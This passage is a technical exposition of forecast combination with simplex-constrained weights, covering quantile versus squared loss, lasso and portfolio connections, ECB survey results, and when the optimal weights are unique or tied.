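Under quantile loss the weights jump as λ changes. Suppose the first forecaster's errors in three periods are 1, 2 and 1 and the second's are 2, 3 and 3, so both always forecast too low. At τ = 0.5, putting all the weight on the first gives a loss of 2. Weights of 1.5 and −0.5 need a budget of 2 and give a loss of 1. These weights are best for any λ between 0 and 1, and (1, 0) is best for any λ above 1. In the QP, by contrast, the weights moved steadily from 1.077 to 1.

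### Why the zeros are exact

If all K weights are positive at the best point on the simplex, then (Gw)_i is the same for every forecaster. This is also the condition for the best weights when negative weights are allowed. So if those weights are unique and include a negative one, at least one simplex weight must be exactly zero.

Zou and colleagues compare several sets of permitted weights by whether they produce exact zeros. With free weights, or weights that only have to sum to one, the least-squares solution has probability zero of containing an exact zero. Zeros appear when the set stops the weights from going below zero, as it does for weights between 0 and 1 and for the simplex. They also depend on minimising the error of the combined forecast. Weights inversely proportional to each forecaster's squared error also lie on the simplex, but they are never zero, because they ignore how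 the errors combine.

The constraint is also equivalent to a change in the covariance matrix, the result of Jagannathan and Ma (2003) that came up under squared loss. The proof is short. Let ρ_i be forecaster i's excess, which is zero for active forecasters, and replace each entry G_ij by G_ij − ρ_i − ρ_j. For weights z that sum to one, the new loss is

z'Gz − 2 Σ_i ρ_i z_i,

which has the same curvature as the old one. At the simplex weights w, every product ρ_i w_i is zero, so forecaster i's value falls by exactly ρ_i, and all K values become equal. The simplex weights are therefore the best weights for the altered matrix even when negative weights are allowed. The Mallows criterion changes the matrix in the same way but with the opposite sign.

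The lasso penalty makes a smaller correction of the same kind. In the pair with variances 1 and 4, a penalty of 0.1 gives the same weights as using no penalty but lowering the covariance by 0.1 and the second variance by 0.2, which is half the correction that the simplex constraint makes.

### Portfolios without short sales

The same problem arose earlier in portfolio choice. In Harry Markowitz's theory, an investor chooses the mix of shares with the lowest variance of returns at each level of expected return. A negative weight is a short sale, a bet that a share will fall. In 2009 Brodie, Daubechies and colleagues added a lasso penalty to this problem. According to Conflitti and colleagues, two of whom worked on that paper, they found that the optimal portfolios without short sales are among the solutions to the penalised problem and contain few shares.

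Schmelzer and Hastie (2026), in *The Critical Line Algorithm and the Constrained LASSO*, connect the two subjects more closely. In 1956 Markowitz published a procedure, the critical line algorithm, for tracing the best portfolios as the investor's appetite for return changes. The portfolio weights move along straight lines and change direction only where the set of shares held changes. Lasso coefficients behave in the same way as λ changes. Schmelzer and Hastie prove that the two paths are the same curve under a cap on absolute weights, provided the columns of the data are in general position. The link between the two problems is the identity

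½ Σ_t (y_t − Σ_i w_i f_it)² = ½ w'F'Fw − (F'y)'w + ½ y'y,

where F is the table of forecasts. F'F plays the part of the covariance matrix of returns, and F'y that of the expected returns.

They note that the cap "never shapes the solution" for an investor who holds no short positions and invests everything, which is another way of saying that the penalty is constant. An analyst can trace this investor's best portfolios with a lasso by letting the sum of the non-negative coefficients vary and then dividing each coefficient by that sum.

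Schmelzer (2026), in *The Efficient Frontier from a LASSO Solver*, checked this with standard lasso software, which stopped before reaching the portfolio with the lowest variance because it does not accept a negative penalty. For the same reason, the plain lasso could not reach the simplex for A and B. Subtracting a suitable vector from the outcomes solved the problem.

Schmelzer found that the lowest-variance portfolio without short sales, chosen from 494 large American companies, holds shares in only 53 of them. When the choice is among 99 diversified portfolios, whose returns are much more alike, it holds only 7. Neither problem included a penalty or a limit on the number of holdings.

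### How many parameters the weights use up

The number of active forecasters also measures how flexibly the simplex weights fit the data. Over the T training periods, the combined forecasts form a point in a polytope whose corners are the individual forecasters' records. Minimising squared loss picks the point nearest to the outcomes. If the outcomes change slightly, this point can move only within the face it is on, and a face with s corners generally has s − 1 dimensions. Schmelzer and Hastie show that the degrees of freedom, the effective number of fitted parameters, are the expected number of active forecasters minus one. Their result assumes fixed forecasts and normally distributed outcomes with constant variance σ². Forecasters who react to recent outcomes violate the first assumption.

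They tested a more general version of the formula by simulation, with 20 observations, 30 variables, a budget constraint and one further inequality. As the budget grew, the degrees of freedom rose from 1.7 to 8.9, and the formula's value was within two standard errors of the simulated value at ten of the eleven budgets.

The result gives a rough check on a fitted combination. Its training loss plus 2σ² per degree of freedom estimates its loss on new outcomes for the same periods. Optimised weights with four active forecasters have about three degrees of freedom and equal weights have none, so the analyst would prefer the optimised weights only if their training loss is lower by more than 6σ².

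### Sixty-three forecasters of the euro area

Conflitti and colleagues tested simplex weights on 48 quarterly rounds of the ECB survey, from 1999 to 2010, using forecasts of growth and inflation one year ahead of the latest figures. They dropped forecasters who had missed more than 25 rounds, which left 63, and filled each remaining gap with that forecaster's most recent forecast. Other ways of filling the gaps made no significant difference.

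Each quarter they chose the weights from the previous five years of data as it stood at the time, before later revisions. They compared the results with the ECB's equal-weighted average of all respondents. To combine whole forecast distributions, they chose the weights by the logarithmic score.

| | Optimised weights | Equal weights | Difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, growth | 2.80 | 2.76 | −0.04 (0.03) |
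| Mean squared error, inflation | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.07 (0.01) |
| Logarithmic loss, growth | 2.08 | 2.09 | 0.01 (0.02) |
| Logarithmic loss, inflation | 1.93 | 2.17 | 0.24 (0.10) |

Optimised weights reduced the squared error for inflation by about 8 per cent. For growth they did slightly worse than equal weights, but the difference was within sampling error. The test is short, because at most 28 of the 48 rounds have a full five-year window before them.

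The combinations used only 1 to 6 of the 63 forecasters for growth, and 2 to 5 for inflation. Conflitti and colleagues call the gains modest and suggest that the forecasts may be too similar for the choice of weights to matter much. They described performance on new data as "good" in the 2012 working paper and "reasonable" in the published version of 2015.

### Three objections

One complaint about the simplex constraint is that the data, rather than the analyst, determine how many forecasters to keep. Conflitti and colleagues suggest allowing negative weights and tuning λ. This usually keeps more forecasters, but increasing λ cannot move the weights past the simplex solution, where they stay once λ exceeds the largest excess. To keep fewer forecasters than the simplex does, the analyst would have to cap the number of active forecasters directly, which can make the problem NP-hard, as noted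 earlier.

The selection is also unstable when forecasters are alike, a known weakness of the lasso. Conflitti and colleagues saw the selected group change from quarter to quarter. If two forecasters have error variances of 1 and 1.02 and a covariance of 1, all the weight goes to the first. If the variances swap in the next window, all the weight moves to the second.

This matters less for the forecast than for anyone who reads the weights as a ranking. The difference between the two forecasts has a standard deviation of only 0.14, while each forecast's errors have a standard deviation of about 1. Over the training periods, the combined forecasts are the nearest point to the outcomes in a convex set, so if the outcomes change, the combined forecasts move by at most the same distance. This bound doesn't cover the next period, when two forecasters who used to agree may differ.

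The third objection is that the constraint rules out useful negative weights. In the pair with variances 1 and 4, the second forecaster's error is 1.2 times the first's, plus unrelated noise. A small negative weight on the second forecaster offsets some of the error they share. If the factor were exactly 1, the second forecast would be the first plus noise, and its best weight would be zero.

Radchenko and colleagues explain the correction with an imaginary third forecast. If the forecasts are 2 and 3, with weights of −0.2 and 1.2, the combined forecast is 3.2. This equals 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 4, where 4 is the imaginary forecast, as far above 3 as 2 is below it. The negative weight moves the combined forecast away from the less reliable forecaster's, by an amount that depends on how far apart the two original forecasts are.

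They propose setting a weight to zero only when it falls below a threshold that the analyst tunes. One of the five versions they study caps the sum of the absolute weights, which is the relaxed budget above. On the ECB survey, the best threshold was often not zero, and even a slight relaxation could reduce the error by more than 10 per cent compared with trimming at zero. The gains over equal weights with the optimal threshold were more than 10 per cent for inflation, up to 20 per cent for growth and more than 20 per cent for unemployment. An analyst's gains in practice would depend on how well they can estimate the best threshold from past data.

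### Shrinking towards equal weights

Diebold and Shin object to the lasso for a different reason. Setting some weights to zero is useful, but the lasso also pulls the remaining weights towards zero, although in forecasting it has tended to work better to pull them towards equality. They therefore penalise the distance from equal weights, either squared, Σ_i (w_i − 1/K)² (the egalitarian ridge), or absolute, Σ_i |w_i − 1/K| (the egalitarian lasso).

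Penalties on the absolute or squared deviations of the weights from 1/K vary over the simplex. The sum of squared deviations, for example, is 0 at equal weights and 1 − 1/K when one forecast gets all the weight. Adding the squared penalty to squared loss still gives a quadratic programme. Under quantile loss, the absolute penalty keeps the problem a linear programme, while the squared penalty makes it a quadratic programme.

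Without a penalty, the best weights for forecasters A, B and C are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If C has weight b and the other two share the rest equally, the squared loss is 5 + 4b + b². When the penalty is λ times the sum of squared deviations from equal weights, C gets a positive weight only if λ is above 4. At λ = 10 the weights are 0.406, 0.406 and 0.188, and they approach one third each as λ grows. With absolute instead of squared deviations, C gets a positive weight once λ exceeds 2, and all three weights are equal from λ = 7/3 onwards.

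Diebold and colleagues apply such penalties to combined densities on the simplex. They also consider the penalty −λ Σ_i ln w_i, which keeps every weight above zero because it becomes infinite at zero. The resulting weights are the most probable ones, given the data, for an analyst whose prior is a Dirichlet distribution centred on equal weights. Zou and colleagues interpret the plain simplex constraint in the same way for normally distributed outcomes, with a prior that makes every point on the simplex equally likely and rules out all other weights.

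Diebold and Shin's partially egalitarian lasso combines the two penalties, pulling some weights to zero and the rest towards each other. The combined objective jumps whenever a weight reaches zero, because the number of nonzero weights changes, so they work in two steps. A lasso selects the forecasters, then a second method averages their forecasts or shrinks their weights towards equality. For A, B and C, dropping C and averaging the other two gives the same weights as the simplex QP.

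They tested the methods without the simplex constraint on growth forecasts by 23 participants in the ECB survey, for outcomes from late 2000 to 2016. The table shows the root mean squared error.

| Method | Error | Average number of forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.50 | 23 |
| Lasso | 1.52 | 2.7 |
| Egalitarian ridge | 1.50 | 23 |
| Egalitarian lasso | 1.50 | 23 |
| Partially egalitarian lasso | 1.40 | 3.0 |
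| Best single forecaster | 1.40 | 1 |

Diebold and Shin chose the penalties in this table with hindsight, to give the lowest error in the test itself, yet the one-sided p-value for the gain over equal weights is still 0.15. The best penalty for the egalitarian ridge was the largest they tried, which in effect gives equal weights. In the partially egalitarian version, averaging the three or so forecasters left after selection did as well as any finer adjustment of their weights. Diebold and Shin concluded that an analyst should discard most forecasters and average the rest, and they later developed methods that average small groups directly, with no penalty to tune.

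### What a tighter constraint costs and saves

Zou and colleagues compare the sets of weights by the bias and variance of the combined forecast. To compare bias, they assume that the expected outcome is a fixed weighted sum of the forecasts. The estimated weights are then on average close to the permitted weights nearest to the true ones, and restricting the set further can only increase the distance between the two. The simplex has the largest bias, free weights have the smallest, and weights that satisfy only one of the two conditions lie in between. If the expected outcome also includes a constant, only the regression with a constant is unbiased.

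The order for variance is roughly the reverse. Least squares with a constant has at least as much variance as least squares without one, which has at least as much as least squares with weights that sum to one. For the simplex, Zou and colleagues give only an upper limit on the variance, the sum of the squared forecasts. The limit is K times larger if the weights only have to lie between 0 and 1, and there is no limit if they can take any value. These limits are too loose to predict actual errors.

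The range of the forecasts gives a tighter limit. If the forecasts for next year lie between 1 and 3, so does every combination on the simplex, and its variance is at most 1 because the interval has length 2. A budget of c makes the interval c times as long and multiplies the variance limit by c². With c = 1.2, the combined forecast lies between 0.8 and 3.2, and its variance is at most 1.44. If the weights only have to sum to one, the variance has no upper limit.

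Whether the constraint helps depends on how many periods of data the analyst has. In the pair with variances 1 and 4, allowing a negative weight lowers the error variance by 0.015 if the analyst knows the true variances and covariance. If the analyst instead estimates the weight from 20 periods with independent, normally distributed errors, estimation adds about 0.05 to the error variance, for a total of roughly 1.04. Estimated simplex weights give about 1.02, and relying on the first forecaster alone gives 1. With 200 periods, estimation adds only about 0.005, and the unconstrained weights have the lower error variance, at 0.99 against 1.00.

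When an analyst doesn't know which case applies, Zou and colleagues suggest using conformal inference to compute a prediction interval for each set and choosing the set with the shortest interval. Conformal inference sets the width of the interval from the errors on data not used for fitting.

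## When the best weights are unique

In the running example, quantile loss at τ = 0.5 is the same for every weight on A from 0.4 to 0.6, while squared loss has a single best weight, 0.5. When several sets of weights would have done equally well in the past, solvers usually return one without reporting the tie, and the others may give a different forecast for next year.

The minimum training loss is always unique, and some weights attain it because the loss is continuous and the simplex is closed and bounded. The fitted values, which are the combined forecasts for the past periods, are unique under squared loss but not always under quantile loss. The best weights may not be unique under either loss, because different weights can produce the same fitted values. If two sets of weights are optimal, then infinitely many are, because both losses are convex and so every weighted average of the two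 sets is also optimal.

### Squared loss determines the fitted values

Suppose two sets of weights both attain the minimum squared loss, with combined errors r_t and s_t. The weights halfway between them have errors (r_t + s_t)/2, and

((r_t + s_t)/2)² = (r_t² + s_t²)/2 − (r_t − s_t)²/4.

Summed over the periods, the loss midway between two optimal weight vectors is the minimum less a quarter of Σ_t (r_t − s_t)². No loss can be below the minimum, so r_t must equal s_t in every period. All optimal weights therefore give the same fitted values, and the optimal weights are exactly the points on the simplex that produce those values.

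The proof uses only the fact that the square of an average is below the average of the squares unless the errors are equal. Asymmetric squared loss and the logarithmic score have the same property, and under the logarithmic score the combined densities at the outcomes are unique. With the Mallows criterion, which adds a linear penalty for model size, all optimal weights give the same fitted values and the same total penalty.

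### Affinely independent histories

Let F again be the table of past forecasts, with one column per forecaster. Zou and colleagues state that an invertible F'F is sufficient for the best weights to be unique. (They call the loss concave in this case, but mean strictly convex.) F'F is invertible when no column is a weighted sum of the others, even with weights that are negative or don't sum to one.

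The best weights on the simplex can be unique even when F'F has no inverse. Suppose two forecasters predict (1, 2) and (2, 4) over two periods. The second forecasts are twice the first, so F'F has rows (5, 10) and (10, 20) and no inverse. With weight w on the first forecaster, the fitted values are 2 − w and 4 − 2w, which differ for every w, so the best weight is unique. If the outcomes are 1.5 and 3, the best weight is 0.5. An unrestricted regression could also fit these outcomes with weights of 1.5 and 0, or −0.5 and 1, but neither pair sums to one.

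The squared-loss weights are unique, whatever the outcomes, if the analyst cannot move weight between forecasters without changing the fitted values. Such a move is a nonzero vector d = (d_1, …, d_K) whose entries sum to zero and which satisfies Fd = 0. No such move exists if the forecast histories are affinely independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others with weights adding to one. If the histories are not affinely independent, some outcomes allow more than one set of best weights. For example, if the outcomes equal the plain average of the forecasts, equal weights fit perfectly, and so do equal weights plus any small enough multiple of d.

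An analyst can test the condition by adding a row of ones to F and checking whether the enlarged table has rank K. This table has T + 1 rows, so the condition can hold only if K is at most T + 1.

### More forecasters than periods

Diebold and Shin use 23 forecasters over 20 quarters. At most 21 forecast histories of that length can be affinely independent, so these 23 cannot be. The best weights may still be unique for the outcomes that occurred.

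In a space with one dimension for each of the T periods, the achievable combinations form a polytope whose corners are forecasters' histories, and minimising squared loss gives the point in it nearest to the outcomes. If the outcomes lie outside the polytope, at least one combined error r_t is not zero, and the optimality conditions require Σ_t e_it r_t to be the same for every active forecaster. Because e_it = y_t − f_it, this condition is a linear equation in the forecaster's history, with the same r_t for all optimal weights. The histories of all forecasters who are active in at least one optimal solution therefore lie on a single flat surface of dimension T − 1.

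The histories are in general position if every set of T + 1 or fewer of them is affinely independent. With two periods, this means no three histories lie on a line. Any flat surface of dimension T − 1 then contains at most T of the histories, and these are affinely independent, so the weights that give the fitted values are unique, however many forecasters there are.

If the outcomes are inside the polytope, every r_t is zero and the equation rules nobody out. Take a single period with an outcome of 10 and forecasts of 8, 11 and 12. Any weights of the form

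(a, 2 − 4a, 3a − 1), with a between 1/3 and 1/2,

give exactly 10. Their squared loss and their quantile loss at every τ are zero, so neither loss can choose among them. If the three forecasters next predict 9, 10 and 14, the combined forecast is 6 + 11a, which can be anything from 9.67 to 11.5.

The chance of a perfect fit depends on how independently the forecasters err. If their errors are unrelated, and each forecaster's run of errors is as likely as the same run with all signs reversed, J. G. Wendel's 1962 theorem implies that the chance of a perfect fit for K forecasters over T quarters equals the chance of at least T heads in K − 1 tosses of a fair coin. Over 20 quarters, this is about 0.00006 for 23 forecasters, one half for 40, and above 99 per cent for 63, the number in the euro-area survey. But real forecasters often miss together, and a perfect fit is impossible if the outcome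 falls outside the range of all the forecasts in even one quarter. In the euro-area study, the combinations had at most six active forecasters, which is generally too few to reproduce 20 outcomes.

Synthetic control has the same geometry, with the pre-treatment characteristics of the treated unit, such as a state that passed a law, in place of the outcomes. Abadie and Shang (2026), in *Synthetic Control*, assume general position and a treated unit outside the polytope of the others, which they describe as the case of primary interest in applications. Under these assumptions, the weights are unique.

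They also point out a discontinuity that matters to forecasters who discount old data. Add an earlier period to the example, with an outcome of 12 and forecasts of 9, 10 and 11, and multiply its squared error by a discount factor v. For any v above 0 and up to 1, the best weights are unique. The third forecaster gets

(4 + 3v)/(8 + 2v),

the first gets the rest and the second gets nothing. The weight on the third is 0.7 at v = 1 and approaches 0.5 as v shrinks. At v = 0 the earlier period drops out, and every a from 1/3 to 1/2 becomes optimal. In synthetic control, a computer search often chooses such factors by how well the resulting weights fit a validation sample. Abadie and Shang warn that the search can exploit this, because setting a factor to zero creates ties and lets the search pick the tied weights that happen to fit the validation sample best. Their method accepts only weights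 that are limits of solutions with positive factors, which here means 0.5, 0 and 0.5.

### Uniqueness theorems for the lasso

Because the simplex problem is a constrained lasso, results on the lasso carry over with some changes. Ryan Tibshirani's *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012) uses the argument given above for squared loss to show that all solutions to a given lasso problem have the same fitted values. It also reviews the result that, for any positive penalty λ, the solution is unique if the data columns are in general position, however many variables there are. For the lasso, general position must hold whichever signs the columns are given, because the coefficients can be negative.

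The lasso theorem has no condition on whether the outcomes are inside or outside a polytope, because a positive λ prevents a perfect fit except in trivial cases, so the errors always determine which variables can be active. Adding a lasso penalty on the simplex would not help, because the penalty is constant there.

If the entries of the table have a continuous joint distribution, general position holds with probability one. The argument takes the columns one at a time. A line through two columns, or a plane through three, has no volume, so the next column falls on it with probability zero. *The Generalized Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Ali and Tibshirani, 2018) extends the result to penalties on combinations of coefficients, such as differences between neighbouring coefficients.

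General position of the columns is sufficient but not necessary for a unique lasso solution. Schneider and Ewald (2017), in *On the Distribution, Model Selection Properties and Uniqueness of the Lasso Estimator*, give a condition that is both. In their counterexample, the columns are (1, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 3), and the lasso solution is always unique despite the duplicate. The duplicates never receive weight, because half of (2, 1) minus a sixth of (0, 3) also gives (1, 0), with a total absolute weight of 2/3 instead of 1. Similarly, duplicate forecasters do not make the best weights on the simplex non-unique if their common history is strictly inside the polytope and the outcomes are outside it.

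Another of their examples shows that ties need not be rare. It has one observation y, two variables with values 1 and 2, and penalties of 1 and 2. Both variables fit y at the same penalty per unit, so there are infinitely many solutions whenever y is above 1 or below −1. If y is standard normal, this happens about 32 per cent of the time. Random outcomes don't prevent ties when the penalties are exactly proportional to the variables' values.

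### A forecaster who matched the average of A and B

We can replace forecaster C, who got no weight, with a forecaster D whose past forecasts were exactly the averages of A's and B's (8.5, 12.5, 11.5 and 10.5). D might be a consultant who reads both forecasts and averages them. The histories of A, B and D lie on one line, so they are not in general position.

Under squared loss the best fitted values are those same averages. Half A and half B reproduces them, and so does D alone, and so do the weights

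((1 − d)/2, (1 − d)/2, d)

for any d from 0 to 1. The loss is 5 in every case. Suppose A and B next predict 10 and 14 but D predicts 15. The forecast is 12 with half A and half B, and 15 with D alone. Ali and Tibshirani warn of just this problem, that tied solutions can lead to very different predictions for new data. The past data cannot settle the matter, because D never disagreed with the average before.

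Tibshirani proposes a way to report such ambiguity. After finding one solution, the analyst keeps the fitted values fixed and solves two linear programmes per variable, one for its smallest possible coefficient and one for its largest. A variable is dispensable if some solution leaves it out. Here A and B can each have any weight from 0 to 0.5 and D any weight from 0 to 1, so each of the three is dispensable, but they cannot all be left out together because leaving out D requires keeping both A and B. The same method gives a range of 12 to 15 for next year's forecast.

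His example has five observations and ten variables, one of which is the average of two others. One algorithm returned a solution with four active variables, and another returned one with three. The average could have any coefficient from 0 to 1.25. One of its two components could drop out, but the other's coefficient was always at least 0.25, because the average can replace only equal amounts of the two and their coefficients were unequal.

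B is also indispensable at τ = 0.9. The best weights without D are 0.4 on A and 0.6 on B. D can replace up to 0.4 of each, which leaves at least 0.2 on B. The possible forecasts run from 12.4 to 14.8.

Near ties are harder to spot than exact ties like D's. If D's forecast for period 1 had been 8.49 instead of 8.5, the squared-loss weights would be unique, with half on A, half on B and none on D. If it had been 8.51, they would also be unique, but with 99.96 per cent on D. This difference of 0.02 in one old forecast moves next year's forecast from 12 to 15. Exact ties are improbable in continuous data, but the loss can still be almost flat in some direction.

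### Ties under quantile loss

Under quantile loss, even the fitted values can differ between optimal combinations. The table shows three of the optimal combinations of A and B at τ = 0.5, where the next forecasts are again 10 and 14.

| Weight on A | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 12.4 |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 11.5 | 10.5 | 12 |
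| 0.6 | 8 | 13 | 11 | 10 | 11.6 |
| Outcome | 10 | 12 | 11 | 9 | |

The absolute errors sum to 4 in each row. As the weight on A rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the forecasts for periods 3 and 4 move closer to the outcomes and those for periods 1 and 2 move away by the same amounts. The histories of A and B are affinely independent, which guarantees a unique solution under squared loss but not under quantile loss. Tibshirani extends his theorem beyond squared loss, but only to losses that are differentiable and strictly convex, and quantile loss is neither.

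The proof for squared loss fails here because quantile loss is linear on either side of zero. The loss of the average of two errors equals the average of their losses when the errors have the same sign, and is strictly lower when they have opposite signs. Two optimal combinations therefore never have errors of opposite sign in the same period. This means that all solutions agree on which outcomes were above the forecast and which were below, except for outcomes that some solution matches exactly.

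With two forecasters, a tie occurs only if the differences |d_t| between their forecasts, added up in order of break-even weight, at some point equal exactly the level that defines the weighted quantile. Rounding makes this more likely. For example, if the forecasts have one decimal place and the sorted differences are 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, the first two add up to half of the total, so every weight between the second and third break-even weights is optimal at τ = 0.5.

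Ties are also common when one forecaster is always the same distance δ above the other. The combined forecast is then the lower forecast plus wδ, and the best wδ is a τ-quantile of the lower forecaster's errors. A sample of T errors has a whole interval of τ-quantiles whenever τT is a whole number, just as any value between the middle two is a median of an even number of observations. With 20 quarters, this happens at every quantile level that is a multiple of 5 per cent. Under squared loss the best weight is unique, because the best wδ is the mean error.

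If the differences vary continuously, an exact coincidence at a level chosen in advance has probability zero, but one can still occur at isolated levels. The programme has finitely many vertices, so as τ rises the solution stays at one vertex and then jumps to another. Both vertices are optimal at the level where the jump occurs.

The dual values from the linear programme show whether a solution is unique. Suppose the analyst has found a best vertex and its dual values a_t. No other weights are as good if two conditions hold:

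- in each period that the combination fits exactly, a_t is strictly between τ − 1 and τ;
- for each excluded forecaster, Σ_t a_t e_it is strictly above the minimum loss.

At w = 0.4 the combination of A and B fits period 2 exactly, and a_2 = 3τ − 2. At τ = 0.9 this is 0.7, which is between the limits of −0.1 and 0.9, so the weights are unique. At τ = 0.5 it is −0.5, which is the lower limit for that τ, and the weights are not unique.

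### Jumps and smooth responses

Between τ = 0.49 and τ = 0.51, the best weight on A jumps from 0.6 to 0.4, which raises next period's forecast from 11.6 to 12.4. The forecast should rise somewhat with the quantile level, but the two weights fit the training data almost equally well. At τ = 0.51, keeping the weight at 0.6 would raise the training loss by only 0.02, on a total of about 2.

Asymmetric squared loss provides a direct comparison, because it has the same parameter τ. Its best weight on A near τ = 0.5 is

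(1.8 − 1.6τ)/(3 − 2τ),

which falls from 0.503 at τ = 0.49 to 0.497 at τ = 0.51.

A small change in the data can move the best weight much further under quantile loss than under squared loss. At τ = 0.5, if A's forecast for period 1 had been 5.99 instead of 6, the best weight under quantile loss would be 0.4, and if it had been 6.01, the weight would be 0.6. Under ordinary squared loss, the weights would be 0.4996 and 0.5004.

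The best weights in a strictly convex quadratic programme change smoothly because moving away from them raises the loss in proportion to the curvature times the squared distance. If the slopes of the loss change by a small amount, the weights move by at most that amount divided by the smallest curvature, so the bound is weaker when the curvature is small. The curvature is large for A and B because their forecasts are 5 apart. It is almost zero in the direction of a near-copy such as D, with its forecast of 8.51, and there the weights jump almost as abruptly as in the linear programme.

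### Breaking ties

A common way to make the best weights unique is to add a small ridge term, λ Σ_i w_i², to the training loss. The ridge term is strictly convex in the weights, so the combined objective has one minimum for any positive λ. As λ shrinks to zero, the weights approach the solution with the smallest sum of squares among those tied for the lowest training loss. The ridge solution has at least as high a training loss as any tied solution, so it can minimise the combined objective only if its sum of squares is no larger, and this remains true in the limit. Tibshirani proves the corresponding result for the lasso, for almost all outcomes. The selected lasso solution also has the largest set of active variables.

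On the simplex, this rule picks the tied solution nearest to equal weights, because Σ_i (w_i − 1/K)² equals Σ_i w_i² − 1/K. It gives A, B and D a weight of one third each.

Under quantile loss, the ridge term often breaks ties without changing solutions that are already unique. At τ = 0.5 it gives A a weight of 0.5, the middle of the tied range. At τ = 0.9 the best weight stays at 0.4 for any λ up to 10, because the loss has a kink at that weight. Squared loss has no kinks, so even a tiny ridge term usually moves the weights slightly.

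When the treated unit is inside the polytope, Abadie and Shang use another rule, following earlier work by Abadie and L'Hour. They add a vanishing penalty on the weighted average of the individual discrepancies, which for forecasters means Σ_i w_i times forecaster i's own squared loss. Among the perfect fits, this favours forecasters who were individually close to the outcomes. In the example with forecasts of 8, 11 and 12 and an outcome of 10, the penalty selects weights of 1/3, 2/3 and 0, while the perfect fit nearest to equal weights is about 0.42, 0.31 and 0.27. Next year's forecast is 9.67 with the first weights and 10.65 with the second.

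For A, B and D, several reasonable rules lead to different forecasts, all with the same squared loss of 5 in the past.

| Rule | Weights on A, B and D | Next forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore D | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 12 |
| Nearest to equal weights | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 13 |
| Inverse of each total squared error | 0.125, 0.125, 0.75 | 14.25 |
| Fewest forecasters, or best individual records | 0, 0, 1 | 15 |

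Weights inversely proportional to squared error are unique by construction, as Zou and colleagues note. They happen to be optimal here because A and B have the same record.

Choosing among these rules requires a judgement about D. If D has so far averaged the other two, a sudden departure from their average may reflect new information or a mistake, and the four past periods contain no evidence about which is more likely. Nearly equal weights are a sensible default because they do not rely entirely on either explanation. Publishing the range from 12 to 15 alongside the chosen forecast is better still.

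### Inference on the weights

Even unique weights are only estimates, because they minimise the loss on a limited record and may differ from the weights that would minimise the expected loss. In ordinary regression, analysts express this uncertainty with a standard error. On the simplex, however, the estimates often lie on the boundary, where some weights are zero, and the usual standard errors can be misleading.

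For the two forecasters with error variances 1 and 4 and covariance 1.2, the best unrestricted weight on the first is 1.077. With 20 periods of normally distributed errors, the estimate of that weight has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so it exceeds 1 in roughly 70 per cent of samples. In those samples the simplex weight is exactly 1, and in the rest it is spread over values below 1. Schneider and Ewald derive the exact distribution of the lasso with normal errors and find the same kind of mixture, with lumps of probability at zero and pieces of normal curves elsewhere. An interval of two standard errors either side of the estimate makes little sense for such a distribution. Resampling the data does not solve the problem either, since Donald Andrews showed in 2000 that the standard bootstrap can fail when the true value is on a boundary.

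A safer method is to test each candidate weight and keep those that the data do not reject. For A and B, the squared-loss weight is 0.5, the mean of the four break-even weights, with a standard error of 0.129. If the break-even weights are independent and normally distributed, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 0.91, so the analyst can conclude little from four periods except that both forecasters deserve some weight.

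For the median, we can get an interval from the same data without assuming a normal distribution. If the four break-even weights are independent draws from a distribution with median w, the probability that all four are above w is 1/16, and the probability that all four are below it is the same. The interval from the smallest to the largest, 0.2 to 0.8, therefore contains the best weight with probability 87.5 per cent.

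*Simple Inference on a Simplex-Valued Weight* proposes a confidence set for the vector of weights that remains valid when some weights are zero or when several vectors are equally good. For synthetic control, Abadie and Shang point to 2021 methods by Cattaneo and colleagues and by Chernozhukov and colleagues, which concern the predicted outcome rather than the weights. The prediction is usually the more useful target for a forecaster. If the next two forecasts are 10 and 14, the weight interval from 0.09 to 0.91 gives a combined forecast between 10.4 and 13.6, before allowing for uncertainty about the outcome.

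More data would narrow this interval but would not resolve the tie with D. As long as D keeps matching the average of A and B, moving equal amounts of weight from A and B to D leaves the past errors unchanged, so any test based on those errors accepts all of the resulting weights or none.

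## Solving the programmes: methods, size and accuracy

Both training losses are convex, so any local minimum over the simplex is also a global minimum. LPs and convex QPs can also be solved in polynomial time. These guarantees may not hold for a QP whose product matrix is built pair by pair from an incomplete panel, because that QP can be non-convex.

### How large the programmes are

The LP is the simpler type of problem because it is a QP without the quadratic term. But it is usually larger, because it needs two extra variables for every period and quantile level, while the QP has K variables however long the record is. With 20 forecasters and 200 periods, the sizes are as follows:

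| Problem | Variables | Equations |
|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | 20 | 1 |
| Quantile loss, one level | 420 | 201 |
| 23 levels, one shared set of weights | 9,220 | 4,601 |
| 23 levels, separate weights | 23 LPs of 420 | 201 each |
| 23 levels, separate weights, crossing forbidden | 9,660 | 4,623, plus 4,400 inequalities |

The difference in size between the LP and the QP grows with the length of the record. For the thirteen electricity models, with a year of hourly data and nine quantile levels, one shared set of weights would need an LP with 157,693 variables, compared with thirteen for the QP.

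The LP with 9,220 variables takes less work to solve than its size suggests, because most of the variables only split an error into its positive and negative parts. Its dual has one bounded variable a_t for each period and level, 4,600 in all, plus the limit c, and only 20 inequalities. A simplex method that handles the bounds directly therefore works with a 20 by 20 matrix. An interior-point method can also reduce each step to a system of about that size, which takes roughly a million multiplications to set up each time. Computing G for the QP takes about 42,000 multiplications and is done only once.

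### Guessing the active forecasters and correcting the guess

If the analyst knew which forecasters were active, the QP would reduce to one system of linear equations. An active-set method guesses which forecasters are active, solves those equations, and changes the guess one forecaster at a time.

With forecasters A, B and C under squared loss, the method starts with all the weight on C, who has the best individual record. The values (Gw)_i are then 7 for A, 7 for B and 10 for C. Moving weight to an excluded forecaster whose value is below the active one's would lower the loss, so the method adds A, the first of the two tied forecasters. It then solves the equations for A and C together. The values are now 9.7 for A and C and 3.9 for B, so it adds B as well.

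| Step | Weights on A, B and C | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| Start with C | 0, 0, 1 | 10 |
| Add A and solve | 0.115, 0, 0.885 | 9.65 |
| Add B and move until C reaches zero | 0.54, 0.46, 0 | 5.16 |
| Drop C and solve | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 5 |

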